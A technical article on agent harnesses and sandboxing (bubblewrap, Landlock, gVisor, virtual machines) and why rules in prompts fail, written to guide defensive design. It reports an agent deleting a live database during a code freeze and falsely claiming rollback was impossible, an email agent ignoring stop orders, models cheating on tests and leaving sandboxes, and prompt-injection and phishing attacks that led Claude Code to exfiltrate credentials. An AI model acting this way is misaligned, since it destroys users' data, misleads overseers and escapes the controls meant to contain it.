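# Self-enforcing agent harnesses: constraints held by the environment instead of the model's compliance

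## What makes a constraint self-enforcing

A self-enforcing constraint on an AI agent is a rule that the software and machines around the agent's language model uphold, whatever text the model produces. The more familiar approach is to write the rule into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Many agents run under both kinds of rule, which look the same in ordinary operation because a model that follows its instructions never attempts anything the environment would block. When the model makes a mistake or someone misleads it, it can break a rule in its instructions, but a self-enforcing constraint still holds.

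A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software calls it in a loop: the model proposes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. Engineers call that software the harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the equation agent = model + harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) is stricter and requires four parts: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's compliance. A system that restrains the model only through instructions does not meet this definition.

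### One command, from text to effect

Suppose a coding agent that maintains a company's billing service needs to delete some old build files. The model emits a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (the shell) and supplies an argument (the command `rm -r build`). This doesn't delete anything yet, because the tool call is only a string in the harness's memory.

The harness parses the string and may then check the call against a policy, a set of machine-readable rules for which actions to allow, deny or hold for approval. If the call passes, the harness starts a shell under some user account, and the shell starts the deletion program. That program cannot access the disk directly, so for each file it makes a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel checks the request against the account's permissions and any further limits on the process, then removes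 the file or returns an error. A command that contacted another machine would also have to get through the local network, perhaps a proxy (a relay that can inspect and block traffic), and any login the remote server requires. Finally, the harness appends the command's printed output to the model's input.

The execution environment is everything outside the model that decides whether an output takes effect, so it includes everything in this chain after the model's text. Liu uses "environment" more narrowly in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report for the United Nations University, to mean the files, shells and databases the agent works on, and places the harness between them and the model. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) draw a similar line in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* but admit that it is not always sharp. Which side of that line a check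 sits on matters little for enforcement, provided the model's text cannot take effect without passing the check.

Red Hat (2026) describes such a check in OpenShell, a sandbox (an isolated place to run code) for agents. Suppose an agent reads a document containing instructions planted by an attacker, follows them, and runs a command that would send its stored secrets to an outside server. This attack is known as prompt injection. The proxy intercepts the connection and denies it because the destination is not among those permitted. In Red Hat's testing, the secrets did not leave the sandbox. The result would have been the same whatever caused the model to write the command, including a simple mistake.

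### Soft rules and enforced constraints

Let *s* be the state of the world that the rules cover, such as the contents of files and databases, the money spent and the messages sent. Let *o* be one output of the model. The execution environment is a function *E* that maps a state and an output to the next state, *s′ = E(s, o)*. A rule defines a set *G* of good states, those in which no violation has occurred.

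A soft rule is a constraint stated in text that the model reads. It affects the model's output, *o*. A model that has read "write only inside the repository" produces forbidden writes less often, so *E(s, o)* rarely falls outside *G* when *o* comes from the model's own distribution of outputs. The rule doesn't change *E*, so any forbidden write the model does produce still goes through.

An enforced constraint is a property of *E*:

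for every state *s* in *G* and every possible output *o*, *E(s, o)* is also in *G*.

This statement does not depend on the model's habits. Because it holds for one step from any state in *G*, it holds for any number of steps, so no sequence of outputs can lead from inside *G* to outside.

The longer a run, the more likely a model is to break a soft rule at least once. If a model breaks a rule once in a thousand outputs on average, and violations are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 500 outputs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Real violations probably cluster, because the distribution of outputs depends on what the model has just read. For the same reason, a low violation rate measured on clean inputs may not hold on poisoned ones. Gertler and colleagues class persistent written guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule", and say that mandatory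 checks need controls outside the model's discretion.

A practical test of a rule is whether it would still hold if an adversary with full knowledge of the setup chose every output in the model's place. A rule that holds only because no sensible model would write a command that breaks it is a soft rule. The test does not assume that the model is hostile. Its result does not depend on the model's character, so it stays the same when the operator switches to a different model.

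The definition has two limits. First, it assumes that the environment works as specified, which depends on certain trusted components working correctly. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base, which AI Engineer, in a chapter on sandboxes, defines as every hardware, firmware and software component whose correct operation the policy requires. For example, Red Hat points out that OpenShell's file restrictions and network proxy both depend on the integrity of the kernel beneath them. Second, an enforced constraint can only forbid, so an environment that refused every output would satisfy the definition even though an agent could not maintain a billing service in it.

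There is no settled term for this idea. Besides "self-enforcing" constraints, engineers speak of deterministic, mechanical or runtime enforcement. Economists use "self-enforcing" for something close to the opposite, an agreement that each party keeps out of self-interest because breaking it would leave it worse off. Such an agreement depends entirely on the parties' dispositions, whereas an enforced constraint on an agent has to hold whatever the model is disposed to do. "Deterministic" can also mislead, because a check can give the same verdict every time without enforcing anything. A linter, a program that flags stylistic and structural faults in code, is deterministic, but if the harness only passes its verdict to the model as advice, the model can ignore it.

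### Requirements for the checking mechanism

The adversary test is older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer. It considered a "presumed malicious" user who had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs. Existing systems failed against such a user because their designers had expected only accidents. A language model with a shell poses nearly the same problem. Anderson also wrote that teams of hired attackers could reveal flaws, but if they found none, the security of the system was still unknown. Likewise, if a model has obeyed an instruction in every trial so far, it is still unknown whether it will always obey.

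Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements, none of which a sentence in a prompt meets. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if the checked program can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any programs that can skip the check become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough that someone can assure its analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

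The study applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a sort of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own region of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Much of the enforcement around agents now rests on the Linux kernel, which does well on the first two requirements but badly on the third, because it has tens of millions of lines of source code.

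Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists design principles that include least privilege and complete mediation, both of which recur throughout agent security. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, defines least privilege as operating with the minimal set of powers the job needs. An agent that is fixing an invoice template doesn't need the production database password, and without it the agent can't reach a whole class of bad states. The slides define complete mediation as checking every access to every object for authority, which is the same as Anderson's second requirement. Agents easily break this principle, because a file-editing tool that checks paths accomplishes little if the same agent also has a shell that can write to the same files unchecked.

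The third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. It follows almost directly from the words "every possible output". The author of a list of forbidden commands must foresee every harmful command an adversary might choose, while the author of an allowlist, which refuses everything not listed, must foresee only the useful ones. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but complete mediation had not thrived.

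### Degrees of enforcement

Products sold as sandboxes differ a good deal in what they enforce and how. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, March 2026) grades their strength from 0 to 4. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a scoring guide, describes the enforcement mechanisms.

| Score | Level | What upholds the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | A program running with the user's full privileges |
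| 1 | Cooperative | The confined program itself, which can ignore or undo the limit | Proxy settings that a program may disregard; lists of forbidden commands |
| 2 | Software | A separate program that the confined one cannot get around from inside, though the operator can reconfigure it | Containers; policy engines |
| 3 | Kernel | The operating system's kernel, in a way that nobody can loosen during the session | Landlock and seccomp, Linux features that restrict file access and system calls |
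| 4 | Structural | Hardware separation, or the absence of the thing at risk | A virtual machine with its own kernel; no network device; passwords that never enter the sandbox |

A limit passes the adversary test only at level 2 or above. The guide gives every cooperative limit a 1, however sophisticated its proxy, because a program that can open a direct connection can skip the proxy. Lists of forbidden commands also get a 1, because an agent can do the same thing through a script or a library under another name. The levels from 2 up differ in which components have to work and who can relax the limit.

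The taxonomy scores seven layers separately: isolation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, actions and logging. A sandbox that is strong in one layer can be weak in another. The cloud sandbox E2B scores 4 for isolation but 1 for credentials, because it keeps secrets in variables that the agent can read. georgebuilds says the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials inside, gives a false sense of security.

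These scores are useful labels but weak evidence. The taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review, and according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, nearly every entry rests on documentation rather than hands-on testing. The scores also don't measure how often a constraint fails. The article applies the scale to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The only permitted way out was a proxy, which the article rates at about 2 for strength. The boundary failed because this trusted component had a previously unknown flaw, not because the models talked their way past a rule.

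### Six rules for a billing agent

Suppose the company gives its billing agent six rules:

- Write files only inside the repository, the project's folder of code.
- Send no customer data outside the company.
- Change the production database only with a person's approval.
- Pass the tests without editing them.
- Spend less than $50 a run.
- Keep the code readable.

An environment can enforce a rule only if it can check, before an output takes effect, whether the resulting state would break the rule. The six rules differ greatly by this criterion, even though they appear in a prompt as short sentences of equal standing.

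The file rule is the easiest to enforce because every write goes through the kernel and has a definite path, which is either inside the repository or outside it. But the rule protects only files outside the repository. A correctly isolated process can still perform an unauthorized destructive operation within its own workspace (Gertler et al.).

The budget is nearly as easy to enforce, because it only requires counting. Nobody knows the exact cost of a model call until it ends, so the meter has to reserve the most the call could cost and refuse the call if the total would reach $50. The agent must also have no way to spend money outside the meter, such as a credential that lets it rent servers.

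Approval for database changes resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder called a prescript, a rule that must be followed before access and allows for human judgment. An environment can guarantee that no change reaches the database without a recorded approval, but not that the approver read the request, so the approver becomes one of the trusted components. For a related reason, the scoring guide leaves human approval unscored, since the governance comes from the human and not from the sandbox.

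The rule that the agent must make the tests pass without editing them has two parts. The ban on editing is another restriction on writes. To check that the tests pass, the harness can run a clean copy itself and reject any work that fails, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own report of success. However, no environment can make the agent succeed, and an adversary choosing the agent's outputs could write code that passes exactly these tests and is wrong everywhere else. According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, no check can establish correctness when people have not clearly specified what they wanted.

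A rule against releasing customer data is harder to enforce, because the environment can check only the bytes and their destination. Whether the bytes describe a customer depends on their meaning or origin, which an adversary would hide by encoding or paraphrasing them. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the goal confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The company can achieve this by enforcing a stricter rule than the one it wrote, either blocking all outgoing traffic or keeping real customer records away from the agent. Both rules would pass the adversary test but prevent some legitimate work. An allowlist of destinations blocks less legitimate work but gives a weaker guarantee, since a permitted destination can still receive customer data. The remaining option is to record which inputs may have influenced each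 outgoing message and use that record to decide whether to allow it.

No one can write down a set *G* for readability. Programs can reliably catch structural symptoms such as duplicated code, excessive branching and style violations, and the company could reject code that shows them. But code can pass all of those checks and still be hard to read, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* reports that neither programs nor reviewing models reliably catch overengineering. The company could also require a second model to approve the code before accepting it. This would enforce the approval, but readability itself would stay soft, because an adversary would choose code and comments that mislead the reviewer.

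## How rules written in the prompt fail

A soft rule holds only if the model still has the rule in its input when it acts. The model must also interpret the rule's scope correctly, have the facts that decide whether it applies, and prioritize it over the task and any contrary instructions in the input. Each of these conditions has failed in practice, and a better prompt can fix only some of the failures.

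### Rules that drop out of the context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long agent run produces more text than fits. Most harnesses handle this by compaction. When the window is nearly full, a model summarizes the work so far, and the harness replaces the history with the summary. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent can reread it from a file.

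In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue the summary left out the instruction. The agent began deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. She had to terminate it on the computer that hosted it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Even if the instruction was lost, that wouldn't explain why the later messages had no effect.

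In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the same mechanism under controlled conditions. Each of nine scenarios gave an agent a rule, then a stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. With the rule still in the context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of episodes, and the two worst models did so in 59 percent. In a larger set of compacted episodes, the violation rate was zero when the summary included the rule and 38 percent when it did not.

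Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 points for norms such as not destroying production data, which models often observe without instruction. The billing agent's $50 limit is specific to one organization, and compaction raised violations of Chen's nearest equivalent, a cap on purchases, by 43 points.

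Larger models lose rules as well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, whereas a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. However, in most of Chen's episodes where a rule was dropped, the agent still didn't violate it.

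Developers can fix much of this with small changes. Violations did not rise when Chen put the rule in the system message, a block of operator text that many harnesses exempt from compaction. Reinserting the rule after every compaction also brought violations back to zero, and added about 47 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text).

These repairs keep the rule in the model's context, but the rule can still lose influence as the context grows. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9 to 85 percent in long contexts that still contained all the relevant information. Chen found no such effect in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but that is short for an agent. Runs of the kind Salle and colleagues studied average several hundred thousand tokens.

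### Rules the model cannot apply

Even when a rule is in the model's context, it may not determine what the model should do. Under the rule "Change the production database only with a person's approval," it is unclear whether approval for one change to the billing database covers a second change that the first turns out to require. Standing instructions can also contradict each other. After Yue described her incident, another user suggested that her agent might have had separate instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

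Names cause a more ordinary kind of ambiguity. The simulated company in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) has three contacts named John Chen: a former outside lawyer, a current outside lawyer, and a legal operations manager on its staff. Company policy may allow a document to be sent to one of them but not another, so an agent that knows the policy can still send it to the wrong one.

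Wu and Gong's study, published in April 2026, is mainly about facts that the model cannot see. It has 120 cases of office work with email and shared files, 60 risky and 60 safe controls. In one risky case, the user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", covers headcount and pay. HR has left it there temporarily, and only HR and management may see it, but no label in the agent's tools marks it as restricted. They ran five models through all the cases and had people review each of the 600 records. The models violated policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs.

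Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the prompt, and violations fell to 122 of 300. The effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 nano still broke policy in 51 of 60 risky cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15.

The study withheld the facts of each case in both conditions, so the remaining 122 should not be read as disobedience. A model might know that certain documents must stay within HR but have no way of knowing that a given file was one of them. It could comply only by guessing from the contents, declining or asking. The prompt discouraged asking by telling the agent to be proactive and "just get things done". Wu and Gong say this probably raised the violation rates, and they describe their benchmark as a diagnostic test suite that cannot estimate rates in real deployments.

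Moving a rule out of the prompt doesn't supply missing facts either. Wu and Gong also built a checker with access to the company's complete records of people, documents and permissions. It would have blocked 267 of the 304 violations in the original 600 runs, with five false alarms. In a separate simulation, it caught every violation when its records were complete, but only about 52 percent on average after Wu and Gong deleted half the entries at random. If no record shows which of the billing service's tables contain real customers' data, a checker will do no better than the model at keeping that data inside the company, unless it blocks everything.

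### Rules that stand in the way of the task

Developers train agents to finish tasks, and a rule is often an obstacle to finishing. The benchmark *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well models follow rules that they can see and that require no hidden knowledge. Each of its 200 tasks combines an average of about seven types of constraint, such as a cap on the number of tool calls, a required order of calls, or a length limit on the final answer. A program checked every step. All nine models violated constraints in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87 percent. The best performer, GPT-5.2, completed 18 percent of tasks without a violation.

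Models can break a rule in more than half of tasks even if they rarely break any particular one, because each task offers many chances to fail. A model that broke each of seven rules only a tenth of the time, independently, would break at least one in 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent, of tasks. Most of the constraints are also clerical, and a model that exceeds a word limit won't necessarily delete a database. The pattern of errors is more informative than the overall rate. Caps on tool calls were among the constraints that models broke most, and Ye and colleagues suspect that training which rewards eventual success through trial and error teaches models to overlook such caps. Detailed feedback on violations helped only partly. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of its violations after receiving it, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 percent.

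In July 2025 an agent broke a much plainer rule, with worse consequences. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on code and actions, and according to SaaStr his instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

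It is unclear why the agent deleted the data. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked at empty query results, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. It may have put the task ahead of the freeze, or the warnings may have lost their influence during a session that SaaStr puts at more than 100 hours. The deletion was possible because the development version and the live app shared a single database, which the agent could change freely, and SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze.

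Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the development database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app, after a warning about possible data loss and an approval. Replit also takes automatic snapshots of the code, the conversation and connected databases.

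The separation replaces the warnings with an enforced constraint, and it would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent's reasons. It doesn't cover everything Lemkin wanted. A user can still approve a published change that removes data, and SaaStr doubts that a planning mode is a true code freeze.

Sometimes an agent reaches its goal without breaking any written rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes cases involving its Claude models. They have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, recognized the benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key, and "helpfully" left a sandbox to complete a task. Similarly, the billing agent was told to pass the tests without editing them, and it could copy a working solution from an old commit and still comply. The author of a prompt has to foresee each shortcut to forbid it, and lists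 of forbidden commands fail for the same reason. Anthropic expects better models to make fewer plain mistakes but also to find more of these unexpected routes, so it doesn't assume that risk falls as models improve.

### Instructions from other people

The operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of every file the model opens all reach it as text. Developers train models to give some of this text priority over the rest, but that priority is itself a learned tendency, which prompt injection exploits. In one case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and uploaded the user's other files to an attacker's account.

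An attacker can also work through the user. In a February 2026 internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a phishing email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and contained a prompt to paste into the coding agent Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with a request to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

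The model had little reason to refuse. Anthropic's model-level defenses are designed to judge what the user intends, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment can stop such an attack, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing request. But the 25 runs all used one prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt works once an attacker has it, not how often phishing would succeed against Claude in general.

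A rule in the prompt such as "never send credentials anywhere" might have helped. But the model would still have had to weigh one instruction against another, and the attacker could have rewritten the message to give a plausible reason for an exception.

### Repeated exposure

The earlier figure of 39 percent for 500 outputs is one case of a general formula. If a model breaks a rule with probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, it complies every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is

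1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Violation rate *p* | 100 occasions | 1,000 occasions | 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Anthropic has published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that tests how easily planted instructions take over an agent. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier results, the figure was around 5 to 6 percent. As a rough comparison, 100 independent attempts with a 0.1 percent chance each would give a 9.5 percent chance of at least one success.

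Rounding alone could account for the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06 percent would give 5.8 percent after 100 attempts. But there are also good reasons to doubt that the attempts are independent. Some situations are much harder for the model than others. If one scenario in ten is vulnerable, with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are completely safe, the average single-attempt rate is still 0.1 percent. After 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds in 63.4 percent of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 6.3 percent overall. Such variation always makes the overall rate lower than the formula's result. Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* as the attempts go on. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

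Other results in this section suggest that the variation is large. When Wu and Gong repeated their baseline runs for some of the models, 95 to 100 percent of the cases had the same outcome, so whether a model failed depended mostly on the case rather than on chance. Anthropic's phishing prompt succeeded 96 percent of the time against a family of models that resists most attacks.

A thousand runs of the billing agent's nightly job are therefore far from a thousand independent trials. If the agent complied on the first hundred nights, it will probably keep complying until an unusual invoice or a planted comment puts it in a situation it handles badly. It may then fail every time that situation recurs. The *n* that matters is closer to the number of different situations than to the number of runs, and nobody knows in advance how many situations there will be.

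By the same formula, keeping the chance of any violation below 1 percent over 10,000 independent occasions requires a *p* of about one in a million. Showing by testing that *p* is that low, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure. Chen's larger experiment found no violations in 270 episodes with the rule in view, but its confidence interval still includes rates up to 1.4 percent. Anderson's remark about hired attackers who find no flaws applies here too.

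### The case for soft rules

Models follow instructions better than they used to. On *CCTU*, o3 completed 8 percent of tasks without a violation and the newer GPT-5.2 completed 18 percent, although that score also rises when a model gets better at the tasks. Anthropic reports that its models have become more aligned on most evaluations of behavior. The companies whose models were studied have since released newer ones, so violation rates may well be lower now. But agents also run for longer and take on more work. If the violation rate falls to a tenth while agents have ten times as many occasions to break a rule, the chance of at least one violation stays almost the same.

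Soft rules also prevent many violations for little effort. Adding general policy to the prompt removed 57 percent of the violations in Wu and Gong's risky cases, without any integration with the company's records. That may be enough protection when a violation is a nuisance that someone can undo. A soft rule also helps alongside an enforced constraint, because an agent told not to write outside the repository wastes fewer steps on writes that the environment will block.

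A rule written in the prompt can also cover things that no checker can test. For example, a model can act on "ask if the request seems odd" or "don't send a customer anything that would embarrass us". A model that opens an unlabeled document about pay may infer that it is confidential, even though no record marks it. The billing agent's readability rule depends on the same kind of judgment, for instance in choosing clear names.

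## Confining files and processes

The rule "write only inside the repository" needs no such judgment. The kernel handles every write, so it is the natural place to enforce the rule.

### One refused write

Suppose the billing agent runs on Linux, and its harness starts each shell command through bubblewrap, an open-source sandboxing tool. Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the file system, where the whole disk is read-only except the repository, which bubblewrap mounts again as writable.

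To make a newly installed tool available in later sessions, the agent proposes a command that adds a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file in the developer's home folder that runs whenever a shell starts. The attempt then goes as follows:

1. The harness passes the command to a shell inside the sandbox.
2. The shell expands `~/.bashrc` to `/home/dev/.bashrc` and makes a system call to open that file for writing.
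3. The kernel follows the path and finds that, for this process, the file is in a read-only part of the file system.
4. The kernel returns an error, so the shell has no open file to write to. The shell prints "Read-only file system", and the harness adds this message to the model's input.

The agent might try again with a copy command, a Python script, or an encoded program. Each attempt still needs the kernel's permission to write to the same file. The kernel checks only the file and the type of access, so the wording of the command makes no difference. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that this kind of limit holds even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

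A check on the command's text is easier to get around. Claude Code lets users list commands that should run outside the sandbox, and it matches them by their text. An entry for `docker` doesn't match `/usr/local/bin/docker` or a script that calls docker. A missed match is harmless here because the command stays in the sandbox, but in a list of forbidden commands it could let a forbidden command run. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that such checks have a general weakness, because an application can inspect a tool call before it starts but cannot see or control the programs that the call launches.

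The kernel's limits do cover those programs. Under Landlock, one of the Linux mechanisms, a restricted process passes its restrictions on to every process it later starts (Salaün, 2026). A process can add to its restrictions but never remove them.

### What each layer has to trust

Several mechanisms can hold such a boundary. They differ mainly in how much software has to work correctly.

Process sandboxes, the lightest option, run a command directly on the host computer and rely on the host's kernel to limit it. macOS includes one called Seatbelt, which takes a profile of permitted actions. On Linux, bubblewrap changes a process's view of the file system, and Landlock lets a process give up rights to parts of the file system.

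Seccomp, which filters system calls, cannot enforce the file rule by itself. A program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the path. A seccomp filter cannot follow that address to read the path, so it cannot distinguish a write to the repository from a write to `.bashrc`. The Linux kernel documentation states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is still useful alongside one because blocking unneeded system calls exposes less of the kernel to attack.

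All of these mechanisms depend on the host's kernel, so a flaw in any part of the kernel that a command can reach might let the command escape. Older kernels can also offer less protection. Early versions of Landlock, for example, could not stop a process from truncating a file, which can erase its contents. Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever restrictions the kernel supports. This is sensible for hardening ordinary software, but it means that the same agent could have weaker limits on a machine with an older kernel, and none from Landlock on a machine that lacks it. An operator who needs an enforced constraint should prevent the agent from starting if the kernel doesn't support it.

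gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host. It is an ordinary program that handles the code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Hostile code would usually have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the host.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides the physical computer among virtual machines, separates it from the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents but doesn't list it as a mandatory control. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives virtual machines as its example of isolated computing for agent-generated code.

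| Layer | What has to work | Start-up | What the agent's code can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel and the software that sets the limits | Low delay | The workspace for writing and, in common defaults, most of the disk for reading |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Starting a container | Files the operator puts in the container |
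| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the software that shares folders with the host | Booting an operating system | Folders the operator shares |

The start-up column follows Anthropic's comparison of its own products, which gives no timings.

Strong isolation doesn't protect files that the operator leaves readable. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the entire computer except certain denied directories, and the readable files include some that hold credentials. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also read almost anywhere by default. OpenAI documents settings that deny reads, but Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read nearly everything regardless of configuration. OpenAI may have fixed this since.

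### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it confines agents in three products. It chose the mechanism based partly on where the agent worked and partly on whether the user could judge what the agent was about to do.

The chat product claude.ai runs code in containers on Anthropic's servers, isolated by gVisor. Each container is temporary, and its file system lasts for one session. The agent can't damage the user's computer because nothing runs there, but it also can't work on the user's own files. Anthropic's main concern with this design is protecting its servers and protecting customers from one another.

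Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and, like the billing agent, needs access to files and a shell. At first it asked permission for every write, shell command and network connection, and within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and write to the workspace but have no network access by default. Most no longer need approval, and permission prompts fell by 84 percent.

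That figure measures interruptions, not harmful actions prevented, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or the period it covers. It does suggest that most of the actions Claude Code had been asking permission for fit inside a fairly tight boundary.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file-editing tools run outside it, under permission rules that the harness checks. Hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points, and local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools, run with the user's full access.

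Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but in one permission mode the retry runs without a prompt. The boundary fails the adversary test in that mode, because an adversary choosing the model's outputs would request the retry. Operators can turn these retries off. They can also run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, which puts the file tools, hooks and local servers behind the same boundary as the shell.

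The third product, Cowork, is for office work, and its typical user can't be expected to evaluate a shell command. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that was always on. The first version ran in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. The only host files visible inside it were those in the folder the user had chosen and in a `.claude` settings folder. The agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user.

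This arrangement had an advantage over Claude Code's because no component in Cowork's first version had the authority to exempt a command from the limits. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and a planted instruction or a careless approval can cause it to exempt one.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the machine because of reliability problems. When the loop ran inside, any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Claude can now respond despite such a failure and help diagnose it. The code that Claude runs stays in the machine, which still restricts its access to files and the network. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact.

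That is plausible for a destructive command, which the virtual machine still confines. But the loop, which parses the model's output and decides where each tool call goes, now runs on the host, so it is now a trusted component. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the machine, updates to the machine caused dependency problems, and some servers needed to reach programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to enable. If one of these servers offers a tool that writes files, the virtual machine does not limit what that tool can write.

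### How Codex compares

Codex uses many of the same mechanisms. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, local commands run under Seatbelt on macOS and under bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, while the cloud version uses containers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes. The default for local work allows edits and routine commands within the workspace, a stricter mode is read-only, and a third removes the sandbox.

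Codex differs from Claude Code mainly in its defaults. Its sandbox is on by default, and OpenAI's *Permissions* states that Codex refuses to run a command when the platform cannot enforce the chosen policy. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the operator has changed a setting. Codex's behavior is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

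The two also differ on Windows, which has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Claude Code runs commands there without a sandbox, unless the user runs it inside Windows' Linux subsystem. OpenAI built its own sandbox because the existing tools didn't fit, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer suits applications with a fixed list of needs, but a coding agent runs whatever tools the task requires. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, offers strong isolation, but Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools. The Home edition of Windows also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

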